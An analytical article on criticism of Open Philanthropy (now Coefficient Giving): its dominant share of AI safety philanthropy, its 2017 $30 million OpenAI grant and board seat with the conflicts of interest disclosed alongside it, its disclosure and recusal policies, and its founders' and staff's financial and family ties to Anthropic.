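# Criticism of Open Philanthropy's leadership and its influence on AI safety

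## The organization, its leaders and its share of AI safety money

Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is an American organization that investigates causes, advises wealthy donors on which grants to make and distributes their money. Most of the money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. The organization works on global health, farm animal welfare, housing policy, scientific research and pandemic prevention. Since 2015 it has also funded AI safety, which includes research, policy work and training meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, and it is now the field's largest philanthropic funder. Its founders and many early employees sympathized with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good.

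Critics object that AI safety depends too heavily on Open Philanthropy. They also object to its 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, and to the personal ties it disclosed alongside that grant. Others think it is too close to Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, or dispute its choice of what to fund and what to refuse. The strength of these criticisms depends partly on who decides where the money goes and how much of the field's funding it provides.

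### From a GiveWell project to an adviser for many donors

The organization grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. In an interview for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna recalled that she and Moskovitz had found almost no help for donors with a lot of money and no fixed idea of where to give it. Instead of hiring staff for Good Ventures, they set up a project with GiveWell in 2011, initially called GiveWell Labs. The project became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell, and the two organizations now have separate finances, staff and governing bodies, but they remain close. Tuna sits on GiveWell's board and Hassenfeld on Coefficient Giving's, and in July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell.

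The change of name marked a move towards serving several donors. At the time, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years on the organization's recommendations, mostly to global health. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% above the year before, and that over $200 million of it came from donors other than Good Ventures. Good Ventures therefore supplied roughly 80% of the 2025 total.

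Giving has since grown again. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that the organization was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 and had given away $7 billion to date. The 2026 figure may be too low, since the GiveWell gift and the AI grants expected that year alone total about $2 billion.

### How a grant gets made

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of the AI teams, lists several ways a grant can begin. Some grants start as proposals, submitted through a public call or otherwise, and some are renewals for existing grantees. Others go to new organizations that the staff create by spotting a gap and recruiting a founder to fill it. Muehlhauser wrote that the balance was shifting towards this last kind.

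A grant investigator then examines the case and often reshapes the proposal. Until recently, more people reviewed the investigator's recommendation. Emily Oehlsen, the organization's president, wrote in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that draws top mathematicians into AI safety.

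When Open Philanthropy's staff approve a grant, they recommend it to Good Ventures, which can still decline. Open Philanthropy explained on an earlier governance page that Good Ventures has no employees and relies on Open Philanthropy's research. In 2024, Good Ventures withdrew from a handful of sub-causes that made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking, and it stopped planning to enter new causes by default (*An update from Good Ventures*, 2024). It also declines individual opportunities that the staff rate highly, which the staff can then offer to another donor.

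Money for a grant comes from one of several legal entities. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists the Good Ventures Foundation, donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose holders recommend where the money goes), a public charity called Coefficient Giving Advisors, and the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, a "social welfare" organization under US tax law. The grant investigators work for Coefficient Giving LLC, which makes no grants.

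On paper, the organization recommends grants and a separate foundation decides on them. But the main donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, hold half the seats on each of the organization's two boards, and Tuna chairs both. Hassenfeld and Berger hold the other seats on the LLC's board. On the board of Coefficient Giving Research, the nonprofit that employs most of the researchers, the other members are Berger and Rakesh Mehta, who holds the seat that Divesh Makan had in 2025. The donors can therefore shape the organization's priorities long before a recommendation reaches their foundation.

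### The people in charge

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, and led Open Philanthropy through its early years. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an essay in the newsletter *Inside the Black Box*, reports that he took a seat on OpenAI's board in connection with the 2017 grant and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. He sits on neither company's board today.

Berger's background is in global health. According to his Coefficient Giving staff profile, *Alexander Berger*, he started as a research analyst at GiveWell, helped found the 2011 project, and became the independent organization's first employee in 2017. He was co-chief executive with Karnofsky and has run the organization alone since 2023. In his 2025 letter, he admitted that he had at first doubted whether the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed.

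Oehlsen joined in 2021 and has led grantmaking on AI and biosecurity since early 2025, with George Rosenfeld as deputy. Under them, Claire Zabel heads a team that plans for the possibility of transformative AI within a few years, and Caleb Watney recently joined to lead AI policy work in Washington. Muehlhauser and Zabel are longtime staff members, but several others left in 2025, including Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith, all of whom worked on big-picture AI strategy. Berger wrote that he was sad to lose them and felt a growing need for researchers who could turn that kind of thinking into a plan for grants.

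Critics of "the leadership" therefore need to specify which years they mean. The person most closely tied to the OpenAI grant and some of the staff who shaped the later AI strategy have left, but the two donors have been involved throughout.

### How much of the field's money?

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organizations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Oehlsen expected the total for 2026 to exceed $1 billion, including $352 million that went out in August.

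Coefficient Giving's total for a single year depends on what counts as AI safety funding. Its grants for technical AI safety research came to $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. In its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the crowdfunding platform Manifund adds up the public grant lists of two Coefficient Giving funds and gets $409 million for 2025. Manifund warns that the public lists omit some large grants, such as $160 million in 2026 to Resolution, a new alignment research organization.

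Published estimates of the organization's share of AI safety funding differ by up to a factor of two. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives about $336 million since 2017, "roughly 30 to 40 percent of all tracked funding from any source". Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* gives the same $336 million but calls it about 60% of external funding. Neither shows a calculation, but because the sum is the same, the totals it is divided by must differ. A 60% share implies a total of $560 million, while 30 to 40% implies $840 million to $1.1 billion.

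Both could be right. Suppose, for example, that one foundation gives $60 million a year to a field and all other donors together give $40 million. The foundation provides 60% of outside philanthropy. If companies in the field also spend $100 million a year on their own safety teams, the same $60 million is 30% of the total.

The same is true of real figures. The $336 million appears in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey updated in January 2025, which took it from Open Philanthropy's grants database and compared it with $2.8 billion of giving to all causes. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* later gives the $336 million as the organization's giving "across all causes since 2011", which is far too low. The survey also gives figures for other funding sources in 2023, when Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety. Adding those sources in stages produces the following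 shares.

| What the 2023 total includes | Total | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund | $80 million | 57% |
| The same, plus safety teams inside four AI companies ($32 million) and academic research ($11 million) | $123 million | 37% |
| The same, plus two $10 million grant programs announced by AI companies and about $2 million from individuals | $145 million | 32% |

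This reconstruction is close to both published estimates, but that doesn't prove either was made this way. Its weakest number is the one for companies. The survey multiplied guesses at the size of each safety team (10 to 40 people at Anthropic, 5 to 20 at OpenAI) by a typical salary, then doubled the result for overheads, which gave a range of $19 million to $54 million. It described this estimate as probably too low, because companies spend so much on computing. The estimate also covers a time when Anthropic had 164 employees, so the 30 to 40% figure is not reliable for 2026.

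Manifund's bulletin provides better and newer evidence for philanthropy alone. Its funder-by-funder figures for 2025 add up to about $566 million, of which Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million, or 72%. The list is incomplete and has no 2025 figure for the Astralis Foundation, for example, which deployed about $30 million in its first 18 months. Even if all of that money were counted in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share would still be about 69%. For 2026, Manifund expects a total of $1.85 billion, including $1 billion, or 54%, from Coefficient Giving.

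So the organization's share of philanthropy seems to be falling while its spending more than doubles. Much of the fall comes from one new funder, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund estimates the foundation's 2026 giving to AI safety at $250 million, but by November the foundation had not published a list of those grants. Without that money, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62% rather than 54%. Moskovitz is also personally providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and about $5 million for the first round of another grant program, Lightcone Commons. Adding this money to Coefficient Giving's raises the share from 54% to about 56%. All of these sums include some double counting because funders give to one another.

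One of the organization's own figures implies a lower share. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. AI safety philanthropy would then total $450 million to $750 million, and Coefficient Giving's $168 million would be between 22% and 37% of it. This estimate is weaker evidence than a list of named funders because it mixes two years, rounds heavily, and was meant to show how small the field is.

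Which share matters depends on the complaint. A nonprofit looking for a grant cannot apply for the money Anthropic spends on its own safety team, so the relevant share is that of philanthropy, which the organization dominates. The case for dominance is much weaker if the complaint is about who steers safety research as a whole, because company spending then counts too.

In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), Jack Lewars, who advises major donors and acknowledges an interest in the matter, would judge concentration by whether anyone else could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one withdrew. He thinks that often nobody could, and writes that Coefficient Giving outspends nearly every other AI safety funder at least tenfold. Manifund's figures mostly support this for 2025, when the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, gave about a seventh as much. In 2026,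 Coefficient Giving's spending is closer to four or five times that of each of its two largest rivals.

### The call for more funders

Coefficient Giving does not dispute that it is too large a part of the field. In an October 2025 post, it described itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to enter the field, correct its blind spots and make their own bets. The staff wrote that they had been slow to act on the view that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive, and were glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller fund with several donors, had been funding some of that work in the meantime. They also noted that Good Ventures declines some opportunities, including some conservative policy groups, and argued that a group working on European policy benefits from having identifiable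 European funders.

According to the post, many of the organization's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. This creates what the staff call an implicit match. If a grantee limits Good Ventures to half of its budget, every dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. With a limit of 40%, each outside dollar lets it accept about 67 cents. Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to push grantees to find other donors. Muehlhauser said that groups the staff admire can still be short of money partly because they are trying to diversify their funding, and money from other donors is scarcer.

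For these reasons the staff believe they can usually point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. The post does not show how they reached that range, and it comes from an organization that wants those donors as clients.

The remedy also leaves the same staff choosing grantees if donors follow Coefficient Giving's advice, although it makes those grantees less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune. The post invites anyone giving $250,000 a year or more to contact the organization's partnerships team, which was then advising over 20 individual donors on AI safety. By May 2026, Muehlhauser described the team as advising dozens, some with billions to give. The post also names two advisers independent of Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which together moved about $75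 million in 2025.

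## The 2017 OpenAI grant and the conflicts of interest disclosed with it

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit less than two years old, and most of its work went into making AI more capable. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its work on safety and governance.

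### What Open Philanthropy wanted from the grant

The money was general support, which a grantee can spend as it likes. In its public write-up, Open Philanthropy (2017) expected that support to be "likely beneficial on its own", but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership and the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this arrangement instead. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI's office about once a week and argue for more alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), for analysis of future policy problems and for high-quality basic research.

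Open Philanthropy's reasoning for the grant started from a forecast that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, might arrive within 20 years. If it did, a leading lab such as OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organizations that only worked on reducing the risks. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two labs that mattered most and wanted to be close to one of them. It accepted that the chance of a very large impact might be small. It was also comfortable with the size of the grant because OpenAI had other sources of money.

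Open Philanthropy's forecast about OpenAI's importance has held up well, but that doesn't show that money and a board seat were a good way to influence the lab.

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review every year and a deeper one at the end of the three-year grant. Staff would ask whether the partnership had changed anything concrete at OpenAI or in their own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and how far the two organizations agreed about AI risk. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be "a significant positive force" for reducing those risks, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one.

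Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published any of these reviews. The deeper one was due in 2020, a year after OpenAI created a for-profit company, the kind of governance decision Karnofsky had joined the board to oversee. In 2026 Berger told Smith that the organization's early bets on AI "have aged really well", but they discussed Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, as the example and did not mention the OpenAI grant.

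### Did the money speed up OpenAI?

The blogger Ben Hoffman objected within weeks in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He argued that DeepMind had been far enough ahead of everyone else to stop and check its work if it came close to building something dangerous, but that a credible competitor gave each lab a reason to skip safety work in case the other got there first. He also argued that OpenAI's habit of publishing its research would help more competitors catch up.

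Hoffman thought it more likely that neither lab's research led towards superintelligence. In that case, he wrote, OpenAI would still draw money, attention and talented people away from groups that worked directly on the long-term problem. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four such groups combined.

Some of his readers thought he was wrong about the race. Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Baidu all had AI labs before OpenAI existed. One reader argued that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol, had done far more to start a race in Asia. These are good objections to blaming OpenAI for the whole race, but they don't settle what effect an extra $30 million had.

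The grant was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, but pledges are not cash. Elon Musk, a co-founder and one of those backers, gave $38 million in OpenAI's early years, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Open Philanthropy's grant was nearly four-fifths of that amount. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies total spending of around $32 million. A grant of $10 million a year would have covered almost a third of that.

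Open Philanthropy's write-up did not discuss whether the money might hasten dangerous AI. Moskovitz addressed the question later, in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He put the probability that OpenAI would not have started up without the grant at "effectively 0%", but few critics need to claim that, since OpenAI was already running. His more important argument was that without the grant, OpenAI would have run short of money sooner, so it would have gone to investors and created its for-profit company before 2019, or its original donors might have given more. He doubted that the grant had sped up AI progress and hoped that it had slowed it.

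The evidence from the court case between Musk and OpenAI fits this account. OPB reported that the founders had decided nearly a decade earlier that they needed a for-profit company to attract talent and raise large sums. But Moskovitz supplied the money for the grant, and outsiders can't check the old messages or the conversation with Karnofsky that he was relying on.

The critic debating Moskovitz asked why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it could have raised the money on equally good terms elsewhere. Moskovitz replied that young companies routinely give seats to their major investors. As he remembered it, Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, had been relaxed about whether Open Philanthropy joined.

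Another exchange in the same discussion produced a simple model in which research is like drawing balls from an urn. Each draw is an experiment that costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. The chance that *n* draws all fail is 0.99ⁿ, so 30 draws have a 26% chance of producing at least one breakthrough. But if OpenAI already has money for other draws, the extra 30 only matter when all the others fail.

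| Money OpenAI already has | Chance of a breakthrough without the grant | Chance with the grant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26% |
| $38 million (Musk's donations alone) | 32% | 50% |
| $100 million | 63% | 73% |
| $1 billion (the full pledge) | 99.996% | 99.997% |

Moskovitz argued that OpenAI could have drawn on the pledged money if it needed to, in which case the bottom row would be roughly right. Musk's $38 million is a reason to doubt that the whole billion was available, so the middle rows may be more accurate.

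He also thought the urn was a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI lab, and had watched investors put in money because they liked the story and saw smaller milestones. If OpenAI could raise its next $30 million that way, it didn't need a spectacular result first. But in the urn model, nobody can raise more money after a run of failures. Experiments are also independent in the model, although researchers learn from failed ones, and the model leaves out other labs' draws. The biggest problem, given that the dispute was about speed, is that a breakthrough that comes two years late counts the same as one that comes on time.

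The grant could also have sped up OpenAI even if the money made no difference. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if $30 million meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else for the seat, which he thought was an endorsement. Someone who wanted to help with AI safety would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's grantees and conclude that it was a good place to send money or to work. If the money did mean a lot to OpenAI, he added in the comments, Open Philanthropy had helped to expand an organization that was increasing the risk.

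A commenter asked for evidence that OpenAI needed anyone's approval, given its famous founders and its success in hiring. Open Philanthropy proposed the partnership, which also counts against Hoffman's argument. Still, some defenders of the grant agree with him that recruits mattered more than cash. They think people worried about AI risk who took jobs at OpenAI did much more to advance its research than $30 million could. It is not known how many of them joined because of the grant, though Christiano and Dario Amodei, two of the best-known, were there before it.

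### What did the board seat achieve?

Karnofsky was one of six OpenAI directors at the end of 2017 and one of eight at the end of 2020, according to tax filings collected in John Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. He left the board in autumn 2021, about 18 months after the grant's three-year term ended. He cited a potential conflict of interest, because his wife was helping to start Anthropic.

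OpenAI (2021) announced in September of that year that Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, was joining the board. Loeber inferred from the timing and the shared employer that Karnofsky had picked her to take his seat. A reader of the timeline replied that Open Philanthropy's right to a seat had lasted only three years, so Karnofsky could have suggested a successor but not appointed one. Karnofsky has also described the seat as lasting "for a few years". Calling Toner's place on the board an Open Philanthropy seat is therefore an overstatement.

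In November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. Altman returned, and Toner resigned. Hetzner (2024) reported that Toner later accused Altman of repeated dishonesty.

Critics see the board's failed dismissal of Sam Altman as proof that the grant achieved very little, since the board could not control the company. Defenders answer that the dismissal could easily have succeeded, and that it is unfair to judge a 2017 decision by the outcome of one dispute six years later. But crediting the grant with Toner's vote also means holding it responsible for the harm done by the failed attempt, including the loss of directors who cared about safety. If Karnofsky had no power to choose a successor, neither the vote nor that harm is strong evidence about the grant's value.

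Loeber worried instead that people with ties to Open Philanthropy had too much influence on the board by then. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group funded mostly by Open Philanthropy. He thought this made their votes too predictable, but he did not accuse either of acting improperly.

Karnofsky's four and a half years as a director are the best test of the grant and the hardest part to judge. Moskovitz wrote that he wasn't sure what he could share for legal reasons, and that it is hard to show what any one director changed. He said that, in general, Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and pressing the other leaders to spend time on them, which describes effort more than results. Another forum user recalled hearing from an Open Philanthropy researcher that the seat had led to good changes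 that were kept secret under a confidentiality agreement, but this account is second-hand and outsiders can't check it.

Some supporters pointed to OpenAI's 2023 promise to spend a fifth of its computing power on alignment. That fifth was based on what OpenAI had at the time, likely a tiny part of what it would have a few years later. Karnofsky had also left OpenAI's board nearly two years before the promise.

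Karnofsky defended the grant while he was still co-chief executive, in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and cared more about the risks than whatever company would probably have taken its place. He also said that much of the point of the grant was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions rather than to boost the company, but he gave no example of a decision that his involvement had changed. The transcript is garbled where he gives his overall verdict, so it is unclear whether he ranked the grant among Open Philanthropy's better ones.

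### Who shaped the decision?

Open Philanthropy disclosed the personal ties at the end of its write-up. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela, and Fortune (2025) describes him as her husband. Good Ventures left these ties out of its shorter page about the grant.

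This disclosure was unusually frank, and most of the later criticism relies on it. But Open Philanthropy did not say whether anyone had recused themselves, and it did not name the grant investigator, who reviewed the write-up but didn't write it. The investigator was presumably not Karnofsky, but he ran the organization that employed the investigator, and the proposal was built around a role for him.

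Open Philanthropy wrote that its choice of OpenAI and DeepMind as the two key labs was "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", at least two of whom worked for OpenAI. It consulted its technical advisers again while investigating the grant. OpenAI's own researchers may therefore have influenced Open Philanthropy's view of how important OpenAI was, although they may have stayed out of these discussions, and Open Philanthropy also talked to other AI labs and safety organizations. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the write-up before it was published, and Open Philanthropy listed the "informal relationships" between the two organizations as an advantage because they would make communication easier.

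Much of this has an innocent explanation. Few people in 2017 both understood frontier AI research and worried about its risks, and many of them knew each other. Open Philanthropy has argued that it would lose some of its best opportunities if it ruled out every grant with a personal connection. That is a good reason to allow such a grant, but a much weaker reason to let people with close ties to the grantee help decide on it. The write-up doesn't show whether they did in this case.

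Nobody has shown that the ties changed the outcome. Some critics consider such proof unnecessary because they think a funder should avoid even the appearance of favoritism, so that outsiders don't have to work out case by case whether something improper happened. Others go further and argue that OpenAI's drift away from safety was foreseeable and that decision makers who face no consequences will repeat their mistakes. They want objective outsiders to re-examine the major decisions that Karnofsky, Christiano and the others took part in.

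That demand assumes the grant was an obvious mistake at the time, which is far from settled. It's also unclear who would count as objective in such a small field. Some people replied that those involved would be less likely to cooperate with an investigation that began by assigning blame, and that less would be learned as a result. The review that Open Philanthropy promised in 2017 would have met much of the demand, since it could have explained who took part in the decision and what the partnership had achieved.

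Publishing a recusal can be easy. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano was joining its board. He also advises the US government body that tests AI models, and the announcement included a one-sentence note that he would recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

### Disclosure and recusal after the grant

In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationship disclosures by default. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that from then on, grant investigators had to report relevant relationships internally, and the people approving a grant would consider them before deciding. The organization also removed most of its old disclosures from its website, keeping a few where the ties were already public or were important to understanding the case for the grant. The OpenAI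 disclosure stayed up, and either exception could apply to it.

Open Philanthropy gave privacy as its main reason, writing that some disclosures "seemed to unnecessarily infringe on the privacy of our staff and ...". The concern is fair, since a full disclosure can reveal who is dating or living with whom. But Open Philanthropy could have protected people's privacy and still told the public more. For example, it could have written that a senior employee had a close family tie to the grantee and took no part in the decision. Under the policy it adopted, a grant page with no disclosure could mean either that there was no conflict or that staff had handled one privately.

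The internal rules are now more detailed. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates or recommends grants to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could cause a conflict, and to update it at least once a year. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors, sources of financial support and anything else that might matter. The legal team reviews it and recommends what to do. The investigator may have to tell the other approvers about the conflict, hand the evaluation to an independent reviewer, or withdraw from the investigation.

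No relationship leads to recusal automatically. The decision depends on how strong the conflict is, how likely it is to cause bias or look unfair, and whether a suitable alternative reviewer is available. In a field with few experts, a conflicted investigator could stay on a grant because no suitable replacement is available. The policy doesn't require Coefficient Giving to publish any of this.

An earlier version of the policy, on Open Philanthropy's website in 2025, gave examples close to the 2017 situation, such as an employee whose spouse is an executive at a grantee and an employee who supervises the investigation of a grant to a friend or romantic partner. The current summary drops these examples but adds a section on boards. Coefficient Giving now generally discourages its staff from joining the boards of nonprofits, especially grantees, because a director's duties of loyalty and confidentiality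 can conflict with their job. It suggests that they attend board meetings as observers or give detailed feedback instead. Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board, which was the main reason for the 2017 grant, would need an exception today.

The rules may still not cover part of what critics objected to in 2017. They apply to "team members", and the public summary does not mention outside advisers, the role Dario Amodei and Christiano held. They also rely heavily on telling the other approvers about a conflict, and a typical grant now has only one.

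## Family, staff and financial ties to Anthropic

In 2017, Open Philanthropy disclosed Karnofsky's ties to Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI in late 2020. They and several colleagues founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion.

Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and he and another former Open Philanthropy employee now work at the company. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, and its founders and employees may soon be among the world's largest donors. Critics object to Coefficient Giving having these ties because it also funds outside work on whether AI companies are safe.

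### A marriage and two new jobs

Anthropic hired Karnofsky in January 2025 without announcing it. He updated his LinkedIn profile, and Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported the move a month later in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*. Karnofsky works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of powerful models. He has said that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

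Karnofsky was no longer running Open Philanthropy when he joined Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his new job has influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, but argued that no mechanism exists to prevent this. That goes too far, since the conflict of interest policy covers staff members' personal ties. But the most obvious conflicts are ties to a grantee, and Anthropic isn't one, so a grant investigator might not think to list a friend at Anthropic when the grantee is a group that evaluates Anthropic's models.

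Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. He had joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and later led the team that investigated the beliefs behind its AI strategy, including about how soon transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith wrote that he would help design Claude's character. He also wrote that one aim of his old team had been to let thoughtful people who didn't trust Open Philanthropy's staff or advisers check its reasoning.

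Carlsmith's move to Anthropic started an argument among readers about whether he should take shares in the company. One reader thought the question mattered more for him than for most employees, because he might someday need to be visibly free of conflicts of interest. An Anthropic employee who owns shares replied that the shares hardly affected his decisions, and that friends and colleagues distort a person's judgment far more. Another reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them.

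If the employee is right about friends and colleagues, giving up shares removes only the smaller source of bias. A funder whose staff have friends at Anthropic would still have the larger source, even if the funder had never owned shares.

### The shares Moskovitz and Tuna gave away

Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and a nonvoting observer on its board. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their shares to a nonprofit so they would not profit personally from selling them. The New York Times reported this on the day Anthropic went public, in an article that Matrice Jacobine (2026) reposted as *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The couple's spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name the nonprofit.

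In September 2026, Kevin Bass published on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. According to Bass, Good Ventures holds a stake in Anthropic that was worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. He says the stake now makes up most of the foundation's portfolio.

The growth is plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion in January 2025, so $500 million would have been about 0.8% of the company. For that stake to reach $7.7 billion, Anthropic would have to be worth about $920 billion, or somewhat more if new shares had diluted the stake. That is between its valuations of $380 billion in February 2026 and $1.5 trillion in November.

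The holder of the shares is harder to confirm because neither of two summaries of Good Ventures' tax filings lists the foundation's investments, which would settle the question. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a collection of the filings, shows $7.9 billion in assets in June 2024, before the transfer. Kindora's *Good Ventures Foundation* summarizes a later filing, with $10.1 billion in assets and $2.6 billion in revenue. That revenue is large enough to include a $500 million gift of shares, but it could instead include an ordinary gift from the couple. Good Ventures had already received $1.9 billion in contributions in the year to June 2023, well before the shares moved.

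Bass's claim that the stake is most of the portfolio depends on the date of the later filing. Kindora labels it 2026, but the grants it lists include support for a training program's winter 2024–25 cohort, so it may cover the year to June 2025. If it does, and if it includes the stake at $500 million, the foundation's other assets were worth $9.6 billion, and a $7.7 billion stake would be about 45% of the total. If the filing already includes the stake at $7.7 billion, the share is 76%.

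Organizations other than Good Ventures could also hold the shares. Siviq, which compiles the names on nonprofit tax returns, lists Tuna as a president or director of several others in 2024, including Coefficient Giving Advisors and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Both pay for grants that Coefficient Giving's staff recommend, so the critics' argument changes very little if either one holds the shares. But as long as the couple keep the holder's name private, outsiders can't tell how much of Coefficient Giving's future grant money depends on Anthropic.

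### Future donors from Anthropic

In January 2026, Fore reported that Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth (*Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, 2026). That spring, Transformer valued the pledge at $37.8 billion, using an estimate that each of the seven founders owned about 1.8% of the company (*Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*). Pollard values the pledge at $112 billion at the listing price, which implies that the seven together own a little over 9% (*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026).

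The pledge has no named recipients, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. But Smith described Coefficient Giving as a favorite of Anthropic's executives and expected it to be one of the two main channels for the new money. If 1% of the founders' pledge came through Coefficient Giving, that would be $1.1 billion, about as much as the organization expects to spend on AI safety in 2026.

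Smith asked Berger about the impression that Coefficient Giving is the "Anthropic Foundation". "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger replied. He said the organization didn't have the same personal stake as others in the hostility between Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives. He also said he had "basically no idea" how much money would come from Anthropic, because its donors are individuals who will make their own choices.

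Berger is right that Anthropic doesn't control the organization. Nobody from Anthropic sits on either of the organization's boards. But in the interview he did not mention Moskovitz and Tuna's shares in Anthropic. An adviser hoping to win Anthropic's employees as clients also has a reason not to offend them.

These donors could also make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, as Coefficient Giving says it wants. But if most of them are giving away Anthropic shares, AI safety funding would still depend heavily on the value of one company.

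### The case against the evaluators

Bass and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* both argue that some organizations that test Anthropic's models, or shape how the public and governments see the company, are not independent judges of it because their funder has an interest in its shares. The funder has more to give when the shares rise, so these organizations would have less money if Anthropic did badly.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* draws on a March 2026 essay about an unplanned cycle in which effective altruism steers talented people into AI companies, the companies make them rich, and their donations go to groups that judge those same companies. Groups whose work is compatible with the companies' plans attract money, while groups that want to restrict the companies struggle. The argument doesn't require anyone to be dishonest or any donor to ask for a favorable result.

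The essay's author suggested testing this worry over five years. If it is justified, wealth from Anthropic should come to provide more than about 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding, and groups that call for binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than the rest. If most of the money comes from outside the industry and the groups' findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic, the author would accept being wrong. These tests are useful but imperfect, since a group can also grow slowly because its work is poor.

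Bass made a much stronger accusation when he wrote that METR, a nonprofit that tests the most powerful AI models, is "on Anthropic's payroll". He also thinks the same money pays for alarming journalism about AI through the Tarbell Center, which supports AI reporting. In his view, the alarm makes Anthropic's models seem impressive and builds support for regulation that would favor the company.

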